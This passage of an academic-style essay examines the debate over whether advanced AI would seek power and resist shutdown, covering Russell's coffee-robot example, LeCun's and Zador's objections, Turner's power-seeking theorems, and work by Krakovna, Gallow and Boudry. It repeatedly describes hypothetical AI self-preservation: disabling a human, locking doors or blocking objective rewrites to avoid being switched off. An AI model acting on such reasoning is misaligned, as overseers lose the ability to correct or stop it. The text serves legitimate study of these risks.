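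Both sides accept much of this argument. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from final goals. In a conversation with Russell, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), Pinker said they probably agreed that having intelligence doesn't by definition imply having certain goals. They disagreed about what an intelligent system does once it has a goal.

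In 2015 Pinker thought the common sense that goes into food processors and table saws would be enough for robots. He thought an AI so good at commandeering energy that it ignored human safety would have to arrive faster than people could design fail-safes. *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his chapter in the 2019 book *Possible Minds*, develops the point with the example of an AI that floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at a fixed level. He called such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also require a machine clever enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what its operators meant. He argued that weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, not an extra that engineers might forget to install.

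Pinker's charge that the machine would be stupid is hard to reconcile with his own premise that goals are extraneous to intelligence. A very intelligent dam controller could work out that its operators would hate to see the town flooded, but whether this affects what it does depends on its goals. Skill at balancing several goals helps the town only if the town's safety is one of them. Pinker could answer that engineers would sensibly make "do what the operator means" the goal. But then the reassurance depends on the engineers successfully installing that goal, since intelligence alone doesn't guarantee the town's safety.

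Pinker's charge that takeover scenarios assume foolish humans is harder to dismiss. He notes that deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent from their peaks, because governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed the designs. This is good evidence that societies learn from failures they survive. It would apply less well to a system that behaved differently after deployment than it had in testing, or whose first serious failure left nobody able to correct the design.

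In 2022 Pinker debated Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who was about to spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI. In the exchange, which Aaronson (2022) published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Pinker wrote that a goal "must be exogenously built into a system" and that natural selection had built many into humans, including comfort, curiosity, power and status. He again ridiculed the fear that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination", and he called single goals such as "cure cancer" preposterously generic. Aaronson's main example was a simulation of Einstein's brain that runs a thousand times faster than the original. He used it to argue that superintelligence is possible, but it is also relevant to motives, because the copy would have whatever drives evolution gave Einstein, even though no engineer had chosen them. Pinker replied that nobody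 was reverse-engineering Einstein's brain and that current AI didn't think as Einstein had.

A reader's comment on the writer Richard Hanania's website shows how the two sides were arguing about different things. The commenter quotes Pinker as writing that the idea of building an AI to maximise its power "could only come from a hypothetical clueless engineer", and replies with instrumental convergence, the argument that AIs with many different goals would seek power as a means to achieve them. Pinker was talking about power as a final goal, and he is surely right that no sane engineer would choose it.

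### Chorost on wanting and feeling

The science writer Michael Chorost made a stronger claim in his 2016 Slate article *Let Artificial Intelligence Evolve*. He argued that an AI could threaten humanity only if it wanted something and, when people resisted, wanted to overcome their resistance. Wanting, he said, requires feelings, which evolved because they are a quick guide to what helps or harms an animal, so that eating feels good and hunger feels bad. In his view, a computer processes bits in an environment with plenty of "food" and no threats, so nothing has pushed it to develop feelings. He gave the example of AlphaGo, a program that had just beaten one of the world's best Go players but took no pleasure in winning and couldn't decide to play chess instead.

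AlphaGo is a poor example for Chorost's purpose. Its opponents tried to stop it winning, and it kept finding moves that overcame their resistance on the board without feeling anything. The word "want" can mean a felt desire or just a tendency to choose whatever leads to some result, and a takeover would need only the tendency. Chorost may be right that feelings have to evolve, but that wouldn't rule out a takeover by a planner without them.

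He then recommended evolving AIs on purpose, in a lethally complex environment where successful robots build more robots. Such machines would develop sensations, then simple moral intuitions, and then better morals as they learned to give and question reasons. They would also have to bargain with humans, who would punish bad behaviour.

In a reply titled *Let artificial intelligence evolve?* (2016), the blogger SelfAwarePatterns accepted the first half of this argument, that a machine without innate desires wouldn't try to take over the world, but rejected the second. The blogger argued that evolution doesn't guarantee intelligence, which is about as unusual among animals as an elephant's trunk, and is even less of a guarantee of morality. Some sharks eat their siblings in the womb, and they are an evolutionary success. Breeding machines to survive would therefore give them the agendas that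 Bostrom feared. Anyone who accepts premise 3 ought to agree with the blogger, because under that premise selection is a source of dangerous motives. Shermer (2017), in a column for a general audience, repeated Pinker's point about alpha males and Chorost's point about wanting.

### Elephants, orangutans and testosterone

Zador and LeCun added evidence from animals. They argue in Scientific American that people link intelligence with dominance only because intelligence helped individuals to dominate among our often violent primate ancestors. They compare intelligence to horns, an adaptation that doesn't give an animal the urge to rule. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females don't seek dominance, though the males occasionally fight over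 females. They conclude that seeking dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

If the biology is as they describe it, the comparison between the sexes is well chosen, because male and female elephants have no obvious difference in intelligence that could explain why the males fight so much more. The comparison shows that a capable mind can lack the motive to dominate. That refutes the view that intelligence alone produces ambition, but neither Bostrom nor Russell held it.

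The comparison is much less informative about what follows from having goals. All these animals evolved, so they can't show what a mind without an evolutionary history would do. Rank within a group is also a narrow kind of power. An elephant with no interest in ruling other elephants may still eat a farmer's whole crop. Similarly, loggers can destroy an orangutan's home without wanting to dominate orangutans. In his interview with The Hub, Tegmark said that people cut down rainforest to make money and drove species extinct as a by-product.

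The comparison with horns fails at the same point. A horn has a few fixed uses, but a planner with a goal can find that something nobody mentioned, such as access to a bank account, would help it reach that goal.

LeCun later made a better argument in the Facebook debate, using orangutans. He claimed that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than hardwired ones, since otherwise clever but unsocial animals like orangutans would dominate too. Orangutans have goals, so their behaviour is evidence about systems that have them. It suggests that instrumental goals have little influence on an animal that forages alone, has little to gain from ruling its neighbours and can't plan a campaign lasting years. Such goals might have more influence on an AI that plans better and has more to gain.

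### The coffee robot

LeCun posted the article on Facebook in September 2019, and a long argument followed in the comments. The transcript is titled *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Elliot Olds, a commenter, opened the debate by arguing that instrumental goals would lead an AI told to make money on the stock market to resist shutdown.

Russell then gave a toy example using a Markov decision process, which is a mathematical description of the available actions, their possible results and the reward for each. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even if the robot has no hatred or survival instinct.

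Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, asked him to respond. LeCun gave five answers. First, he said, the robot's reason to survive disappears once it has delivered the coffee. Second, only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Third, only someone incompetent would leave out a way to add terms to the objective later. Fourth, even a superintelligent machine would be open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person far cleverer than itself. Fifth, a second machine built solely to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

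Zador questioned whether switching off the human was the robot's best plan. Humans might retaliate or build protector robots. If the robot was so powerful that nothing threatened it, it could protect itself in infinitely many other ways, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He thought the situations in which killing everyone was the best plan were probably "close to a set of measure 0", meaning a vanishingly small share of all possibilities.

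A little arithmetic makes it easier to see what each man had established. Let the coffee be worth 1. If the robot leaves the human alone, the human switches it off with probability $p$ before it finishes, so it can expect $1 - p$. If it disables the human, retaliation ends the task with probability $q$, and the designers have also subtracted a penalty $c$ for doing such a thing. It can then expect $1 - q - c$. Disabling the human pays only if

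$$q + c < p.$$

With $p = 0.05$, the cases come out like this:

| Case | $q$ | $c$ | Leave the human alone | Disable the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's robot, with nothing to fear | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| A slight risk of retaliation | 0.01 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Zador's case | 0.3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| LeCun's case | 0.01 | 10 | 0.95 | −9.01 |

Russell is right about the example he defined, and a slight risk of retaliation doesn't change the result. As with Omohundro's chess robot, the motive comes from an objective that includes neither people nor survival, so it doesn't have to be an evolved or installed instinct. He hasn't shown that the numbers would be similar for real robots.

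Zador is right that retaliation can reverse the answer. But this depends on his value for $q$, which would fall as machines became stronger or better at acting unobserved. Even at $q = 0.3$, the robot does better by disabling the human if its chance of being switched off is 0.4. Zador also concedes a good deal in his point about force fields. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid, and lasting control over the off switch would be a large part of a takeover even if everyone survived it.

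Zador replied that killing people to get coffee would be as unnatural as answering 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4. An exact optimiser picks whichever answer scores highest, however unnatural it is. A trained network may well favour natural answers, so his analogy is more convincing for real systems than for Russell's toy example.

LeCun's penalty works when the designers have thought of the action. Suppose they have penalised disabling the human but not locking the kitchen door. If locking it removes the danger and carries a 2 percent risk of trouble, the robot can expect 0.98, which beats 0.95. Richard Mallah, another participant, pointed out this difficulty, saying that there are too many caveats to add each one explicitly and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they have finished trying to do so. LeCun's plan to add terms later has the same problem.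 If $p$ is the chance that somebody will rewrite the robot's objective before the coffee arrives, the same inequality gives the robot a reason to prevent the rewrite, just as Omohundro's chess robot had reason to resist being changed to play checkers.

His remark about the delivered coffee is correct, and it suggests a safety measure, giving machines short tasks that end. But many of the jobs people most want to hand over, like running a business, don't end.

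### Clickthroughs and carbon

LeCun compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would kill people, and asked why anyone would build one. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the thread, similarly asked why people would build machines that don't share their values. Russell answered that they do so "all the time". Social media companies had built systems to maximise how often users click on what they see, and fossil-fuel companies maximise profit. In both cases somebody chose a fixed objective that left out things people care about.

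Summing up, Bengio thought the question was whether people could handle the gap between a machine's objective and human values. He found it reasonable to hope so, but not certain. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success and Russell wasn't. The remaining 0.1 percent isn't negligible, because a 0.1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to an expected eight million deaths. Bengio was also concerned that a single greedy or careless person might release a dangerous AI even if everybody else knew how to build safe ones, a risk that the coffee robot example leaves out.

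LeCun saw nothing new in the problem. Parents correct children's values by teaching, and governments correct people and companies by law. He thought machines should be easier to correct, because engineers can modify their objectives directly. Facebook had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier, and about two years earlier it had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He accepted that there would be mistakes, as with early jetliners that lost their wings, but thought nobody was likely to build a threat to humanity's existence by accident. He wrote that such threats "have to be explicitly designed as such".

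This is the strongest form of premise 3, that a catastrophe requires somebody who intends it. Russell argued against it with LeCun's own example. Facebook had given the objective of maximising clickthroughs to a system that connects with billions of people for hours every day, and stopped because it was the wrong objective. Russell also asked who had explicitly designed climate change. People created corporations to make money, and many regard the resulting climate change as a near-existential threat that nobody intended.

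Climate change isn't a takeover by machines, and LeCun could fairly have said that its decades of warning support his confidence in noticing problems early. But nobody designed it, so the claim about explicit design fails as a general rule. LeCun soon conceded the underlying point. He proposed that both sides could agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, and that objectives must therefore be easy to update. He described the remaining disagreement as being about the risk of "inadvertently producing" a powerful system with a bad objective that people were somehow unable to change.

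He also argued that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous, a point Russell's examples don't address. Engineers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, and it then carried out its task without using that objective, so it had no way to depart from what it had learned. He added that nobody had a good design for a machine that invents new strategies in the real world. Russell answered that one can foresee trouble from better optimisers without knowing how they will work. In his last contribution, Bengio argued that the more powerful an agent is, the more easily it can exploit a flaw in its objective and the more damage the flaw does, which leaves less time to react.

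### Evolution and an invalid inference

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, followed the debate with frustration because he was then trying to prove theorems about the same question. According to the line under the headline of Zador and LeCun's article, AI has no survival instinct because it never needed to evolve. Turner noticed that this doesn't follow, since even if evolution produces a survival instinct, something else might produce one too.

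As with premise 3, the inference is valid only if evolution is the only source of such an instinct, which is the point in dispute. A weaker version, based on probabilities, is sound. If a survival instinct is more likely in evolved minds than in minds in general, then learning that a mind didn't evolve must make the instinct less likely, because the overall rate is an average of the rates for evolved and unevolved minds. The line under the headline is right to that extent.

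The size of the effect depends on how common self-protection is among minds that didn't evolve. Imagine 100 kinds of mind, half of which evolved, and suppose that 49 of the evolved ones protect themselves. If none of the others do, learning that a mind didn't evolve lowers the probability that it protects itself from 49 percent to zero. If 40 of the others do, perhaps because they have long-term goals and can plan, the probability falls only from 89 percent to 80. Observations of elephants and orangutans fit both cases equally well, because both animals evolved.

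Turner concluded that the participants should have debated how likely it is, given a fixed environment and fixed beliefs about what objective the AI might have, that seeking power would be the best policy or that training would teach it. He credited the article with one good point, that people choose the AI's objective and need not choose one that rewards seeking power. He didn't think anyone had changed their mind much.

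### LeCun in 2023

LeCun was still making the case in June 2023, when he went to Toronto for a public debate on whether AI is an existential threat. He told The Hub beforehand that machines with superhuman intelligence won't have human drives. He argued that evolution gave humans relationships of dominance and submission because they are a social species with a hierarchy, like baboons and chimpanzees, while orangutans have no desire to dominate anyone. On Twitter he compared future AI systems to a politician's staff, who are often smarter than their boss and mostly don't want the boss's job.

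The comparison shows that a subordinate can be clever and content, but not how to make one, and a politician who employs thousands of people has to worry about the few who do want the politician's job. LeCun answered that people would build machines "to be subservient to us". He argued that general intelligence wouldn't emerge by itself. Engineers would have to build it deliberately, starting with systems much less intelligent than humans, in a closed environment where they could switch the program off. He compared asking for proof of safety now to asking for safe turbojets in 1930. If nobody could make the machines safe, he argued, nobody would build them, just as governments and companies had given up on nuclear-powered cars.

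Tegmark, who spoke for the other side that evening, doubted that companies would hold back. People had warned for years against connecting powerful systems to the internet, teaching them to write code or teaching them to manipulate humans, and he said commercial pressure had already led companies to ignore the warnings.

By this stage LeCun's argument relied less on evolution. Evolution explained why a machine wouldn't inherit an ape's ambitions, but the promise of a subservient machine depended on engineers giving it the right objective, which LeCun acknowledged would be difficult. He also said that current chatbots, which produce text one word after another, were "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if developers scaled them up to human level, which he didn't believe was possible. He had a safer design in mind, but he hadn't built it and didn't know whether it worked. In 2023 he bet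 that the chatbots' architecture would disappear within five years.

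## From 2019: what has been proved about power-seeking

The central question in the Facebook debate was whether a machine would have reason to seek power, but nobody defined power. To clarify the dispute, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) defined it and proved theorems about it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They revised this work for a conference in 2021.

### Power as the ability to reach many goals

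In a Markov decision process, the kind of model Russell used for his coffee robot, an agent's actions move it between states, and a reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. When $\gamma$ is 0, only the reward at the next step counts, and when it is close to 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as those in the present.

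Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed, vary the reward function, and ask which actions are optimal for most of the reward functions. They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, at goals from a wide range:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the reward an optimal policy would collect from state $s$ under the reward function $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't control which state it starts in, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. An action seeks power if it leads to states with more power. In this sense, an agent has more power when it has money and less when it is tied up.

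### A fork with four end states

Suppose an agent is at a fork. The left branch leads to permanent shutdown. The right branch leads to a junction where the agent can choose one of three end states, A, B or C, to stay in. The agent is so far-sighted that only the end state matters to it. Each of the four end states has a reward drawn independently from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the optimal policy turns right three times in four. If every reward between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

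The result doesn't depend on random draws. Take any set of rewards that makes shutdown the best outcome, and swap its reward with that of each other end state in turn:

| Rewards | Shutdown | A | B | C | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 | Left |
| Swap shutdown and A | 5 | 10 | 3 | 0 | Right |
| Swap shutdown and B | 3 | 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| Swap shutdown and C | 0 | 5 | 3 | 10 | Right |

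Each arrangement that favours shutdown produces three that don't, and no two starting arrangements produce the same one. Of the 24 ways to hand out these four rewards, 6 favour shutdown and 18 favour turning right. The theorem proved by Turner and colleagues guarantees only that at least half the arrangements favour the side with more options, and they left open whether more available swaps would strengthen the result. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that they do, which gives the three-quarters in this example.

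The general theorems cover any environment with finitely many states in which one set of possible futures contains a copy of another. For an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, suppose a ghost waits on the left. Moving left leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures open. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

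This theorem is a problem for the adaptation argument. The agent at the fork avoids shutdown under most reward functions, even though it has no survival instinct, rivals or ancestors, only a list of outcomes and a rule for picking the best one. Omohundro had reached a similar conclusion informally, but the theorem makes the required assumptions explicit, and they don't include an evolved drive.

The theorem is also less alarming than the paper's title suggests. An agent that picked its end state at random from A, B, C and shutdown would also avoid shutdown three times in four, so the tendency partly reflects there being more ways to be running than to be off. If A, B and C differ only in ways that the reward function ignores, they have the same reward, and shutdown is best half the time. The word "power" also covers harmless behaviour. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a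 room will tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it would close off options.

Seeking power is also not always optimal. An appendix describes a small environment in which one move leads to a state that can reach three end states, and another leads to a state that can reach only two of them. The first state has more power (3/4, compared with 2/3 for the second). But going through it is an unnecessary detour when the best end state is one of the two that both states can reach, so if rewards are drawn at random, the move towards greater power is optimal only a third of the time.

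### From optimal policies to trained systems

Developers choose reward functions deliberately rather than at random. If they want the agent at the fork to accept shutdown, they can give shutdown the highest reward, and the optimal policy will always turn left. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also note that learned policies are rarely optimal and that real agents seldom observe everything relevant. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and they say they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

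Turner and Tadepalli replaced the assumption of optimality with retargetability, which roughly means that changing a decision-making procedure's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose Pac-Man's choice depends on a setting from 1 to 6, and he dies if it is 1 and escapes otherwise. This is a poor way to play, but the procedure is retargetable, and five of its six settings keep Pac-Man alive. A procedure that chooses death at every setting isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

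Turner and Tadepalli then considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and treasure. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever rewards are assigned to the items. A better algorithm could learn to fetch a sword from a later room. If it stays in the first room because the key there carries a higher reward than the sword, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. They speculate that impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can redirect them in this way, and that sufficiently advanced training will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power. On this view, their agents were harmless in 2022 because they couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to resist their designers.

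If that is right, premise 4 of the adaptation argument is harder to defend. Nobody would have to design power-seeking in, since companies would only have to build training methods that work for many different tasks, which they already want to do. But the theorem is about how many of the possible settings lead to power-seeking, and developers choose particular settings. Turner and Tadepalli say their results give no cause for concern in some cases, including when the AI is aligned with human interests.

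Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, both at DeepMind, tried to take training into account in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They began with the fact that many goals can fit the same training record. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin always sits at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fits both the goal of reaching the coin and that of reaching the end. They call all the goals that fit the record the training-compatible goal set.

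Now put the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can either shut down or carry on. Training never visited the states it can reach from here, so it never tested what the agent's goal implies about them. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of another unvisited state leaves the behaviour in training unchanged, and the altered goal therefore belongs to the compatible set too. If there are $n$ suitable states that a far-sighted agent could keep returning to, each compatible goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that don't. The share of goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown is then at least

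$$\frac{n}{n+1},$$

or three-quarters when $n$ is 3 and 99 percent when $n$ is 99.

This comes closer to real systems than a draw from all possible goals, but the assumptions are severe, as Krakovna and Kramar say. The agent has to learn a goal, and training has to be equally likely to produce any compatible goal. No state from training can be reachable from the new situation, so the theorem may not cover a system that regularly met shutdown commands in training. Rewards can't be negative, which excludes an agent that finds every available state unpleasant and would be better off switched off. The assumption of equal likelihood seems to me the least supported, because it takes the place of evidence about which goals training favours.

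Turner has also objected to reading his work as if reward functions specified a system's goals. Writing as TurnTrout, he calls this a misconception in a note added to his comments on the Facebook debate. He now thinks of reward as a signal that shapes the network during training, or "chisels circuits into the AI", and a network shaped this way need not try to obtain reward afterwards. Turner and Tadepalli make the same point in a footnote, but speculate that different rewards would still instil different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities. Predicting a trained system's behaviour by counting reward functions therefore also requires an argument about how reward shapes goals, which the theorems don't contain.

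### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what follows if people know nothing about what a superintelligent agent, Sia, wants. Her desires assign a number to every way the world could turn out. Gallow draws these numbers at random and works out which option she would probably choose in a given decision if she were perfectly rational. This setup grants Bostrom a good deal. Gallow thinks it fair to ask whether Sia would have desires at all, and whether training her for a task would make a desire to do that task more likely than the alternatives, but sets both questions aside.

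Gallow mainly objects that people confuse what would be useful to have with what it makes sense to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, if Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, pausing to build up resources would make that person wait longer. Gallow also argues that we can't assume the downsides of gaining power would be trivial for a superintelligence, because a downside is something an agent doesn't want, and nobody knows what Sia wants.

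He sets a low bar for counting an option as a convergent means. If Sia has $n$ options, she only has to be more likely than $1/n$ to choose it, so with ten options an 11 percent chance is enough. Even so, he finds only three biases. Sia tends to favour options that leave less to chance, options that preserve her present desires, and options that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or improving her own mind.

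The bias against chance can be quite small. Suppose Sia has three options. Two lead to a certain outcome each, and the third tosses a coin between two further outcomes. If she values all four outcomes independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, the value of the coin toss is the average of two draws. It will be the best option with probability

$$\mathbb{E}[M^2]=\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{24}=\tfrac{7}{24}\approx 29\%,$$

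where $M$ is that average. Without any bias the figure would be 33 percent, so this hardly helps anyone predict what Sia will do.

The bias towards later choices can be much larger. At the four-state fork, for example, it favours turning right by three to one. But the option that leaves Sia more choices isn't always the one that lets her survive. Suppose one door leads to a single task that she will do forever, and the other leads to a room where she must pick one of five successors and then switch herself off. If the value she places on each of the six outcomes is set independently and in the same way, the chance that she chooses the room is five in six. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

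In replies to comments on a draft, Gallow agreed that the random draw was the place for critics to object, and asked which other distribution they had in mind. Drawing goals at random is a fair way to challenge Bostrom, whose thesis concerns a wide range of goals, but it makes Gallow's result less informative about actual AI systems. Developers select for systems that finish long tasks, and the goals of such systems may give them much more reason to stay in operation than random preferences over whole worlds would. Those goals may also include a strong preference for obeying instructions, which would weaken that reason.

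Later work has mostly narrowed the thesis without abandoning it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal. But it doubts that the idea often helps with prediction, because in many situations an agent's options can't be usefully ranked by power. It expects the idea to predict more when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This is plausible, because an agent with that much power could do almost anything its other options would allow. It is also a difficulty for defenders of the adaptation argument, since a takeover is that kind of opportunity. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues, more basically, that the thesis needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal and that existing accounts don't support its dangerous form.

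*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes even the bias towards preserving desires, which Gallow accepts. Rationality about means requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it currently has. An agent that drops its goal no longer has it, so it doesn't violate this requirement. By this argument, Omohundro's chess robot would not be irrational to let someone replace its goal of playing chess with one of playing checkers. That may be right about the concept of rationality, but a program that chooses actions by predicting how many games of chess will follow would still give a low score to letting its owner change the goal.

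Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that it matters how far an agent would go to gain power. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Showing that an agent would seek some power is therefore not enough. Nor is showing that it is misaligned, since an AI that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned but gives us no reason to expect a takeover. The case for catastrophe requires many agents to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad argues that neither informal arguments nor Turner's theorem establishes this.

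He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The refusal is better evidence that GPT-4o understands those reasons than that it is motivated by them, just as Pinker's dam controller could understand its operators without sharing their concern for the town. But his point about degree doesn't depend on this example, and the theorems don't address it. They show which option is best for most goals, but not how much harm an agent would accept in pursuing its goal.

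In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argued that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had failed to show that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. They replied, again citing instrumental convergence as a reason to expect AI systems to seek power and self-preservation.

### Boudry on the word "goal"

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that the whole debate rests on an unfortunate accident of language, the use of "goal" for two different things. An evolved creature's goals, he says, are lasting drives that operate in every context and belong to a self with a deep impulse to survive, while a digital system's goals are narrow targets that depend on context and involve no self. He argues that people start with a machine that has the second kind of goal and then expect it to behave like a creature that has the first.

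In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry illustrates this with a chess program. It chooses moves that help it win, but no chess program has resisted being switched off just before checkmate. He proposes that developers give AI systems conditional goals with time limits, which the systems would pursue only while running and always subject to further instructions. Developers could also add a clause that reduces the reward to zero if the system resists shutdown. Boudry accepts that unsupervised natural selection among machines could produce the other kind of goal, a possibility he has explored with Simon Friederich.

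His distinction shows that many popular warnings move too quickly from a program with a target to a program with ambitions. But it leaves out the case that matters most to Turner's theorems. The agent at the fork doesn't have the evolved kind of goal, but the argument requires only that it plan in a world where it can be shut down. It does, like Omohundro's chess robot and unlike an ordinary chess program.

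Boudry's proposal also needs careful wording. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for every hour it works on an eight-hour job, but only while it is running. After two hours, someone orders it to stop. It will have 20 points if it obeys and 80 if it blocks the order, so the condition "only while running" gives it a reason to resist. His extra clause fixes this by reducing the reward for resistance to zero, but like LeCun's penalty, it covers only the kinds of resistance that the designers have thought of. Giving the agent the missing 60 points whenever it is stopped would also remove the incentive in this example. An agent can therefore be indifferent to shutdown in principle, as Boudry wants, but only if the designers get the details right. Turner's warning about reward also applies to these clauses.

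A related disagreement is whether AI systems have unified goals. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind objected that a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes advanced AI will arrive as a single entity with its own drives. The group replied that people in the leading laboratories talk about AI motives because it helps them predict behaviour, and that its scenario contains many AIs with different goals. Boudry thinks this misses the point, which is whether any single system's goals are coherent enough to treat it as one agent. The theorems can't settle this, since they either assume a consistent reward function or describe a training process without showing that real training has the required properties.

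One reader replied to Boudry that chatbots had lacked goals a year or so earlier, but that newer agents pursue goals for about an hour at a time and that this period keeps growing. Another cited the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that a system can work against people without malice or an ego. Longer tasks weaken Boudry's comparison with chess programs, though a system can work on a task for hours and still stop when told.

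### What this does to premise 3

None of the theorems gives a counterexample to premise 3, the claim that complex goal-directed machinery comes only from selection or deliberate design. They assume an agent that already plans well, or a training process that already finds good policies, and don't explain where that ability comes from. They do strengthen Omohundro's and Bostrom's case against premise 2, by showing that such an agent needs no further complex machinery to have a reason to avoid shutdown. Premise 3 may therefore well be true and still have little bearing on that motive.

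Fourie (2025) helps describe the result in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*. He thinks an AI system, like a bed, has a purpose because people give it one. But once people give a system a goal that takes a long time to achieve, certain conditions become necessary for achieving it, whether or not anyone wanted the system to protect those conditions. He distinguishes this from accidents, in which training, user requests and circumstances combine unluckily. A reason to avoid shutdown can therefore follow from a goal that somebody deliberately installed, so it can be unintended without arising by chance. Premise 3 does not rule this out, because its exception for deliberate design allows the original goal.

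The mathematics is much less informative about how likely a takeover is. Defenders of the adaptation argument can still rely on premise 4 if they show that training favours obedience, a strong aversion to harm, or goals too short-lived to make control worth having. Krakovna and Kramar assume that every compatible goal is equally likely, but only evidence about training can show that the defenders are wrong.

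## From 2019: whether training can produce goals nobody chose

The theorems about power-seeking don't explain how a machine that never evolved would acquire a dangerous goal. Critics of the adaptation argument say it could acquire one through training, which can also involve heavy selection. If they are right, the absence of an evolutionary history doesn't settle whether premise 4 is true, and the answer depends on what training favours.

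### Evolution and gradient descent compared

Training and evolution both build on what works, but they differ in most of the details:

| | Evolution | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes, across a population | All the parameters of one network |
| What counts as success | Surviving offspring | A low error or a high reward on the training tasks |
| How parts come together | Useful mutations spread one after another, and mating reshuffles them | Every parameter moves at once, in the direction that improves the result |
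| What the process changes | DNA, which builds a brain indirectly | The network itself |
| How long it takes | Many generations | Hours to months |

Yudkowsky's ten-gene calculation assumed that a part was worth nothing to his imaginary animals without the other nine, and that mating kept breaking up complete sets. Gradient descent has no mating, and the parts of a network can work at partial strength. Suppose a network's output is the product of ten parameters, each of which starts at 0.5, and the right output is 1. The output begins at 1/1024, the same figure as Yudkowsky's. But a slight increase in any parameter slightly increases the product, so with a squared error and a step size of 0.05, all ten rise together from the first step. After 300 steps the output is still below 3 percent of what it should be, but the parameters are now large enough that increasing any one of them raises the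 output much more than it did at the start. By step 330 the output is above 99 percent.

Multiplying the odds together is therefore of little use for understanding gradient descent, and the parts don't have to arrive one at a time. Interdependence between the parts can still stop training altogether. If two of the ten parameters start at exactly zero, changing any single parameter leaves the product at zero, so every slope is zero and the network never improves. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a realistic version of this problem. Training can reach a mechanism only through a series of networks that each do roughly as well as the last or better, but a planning mechanism might not help until much of it is in place.

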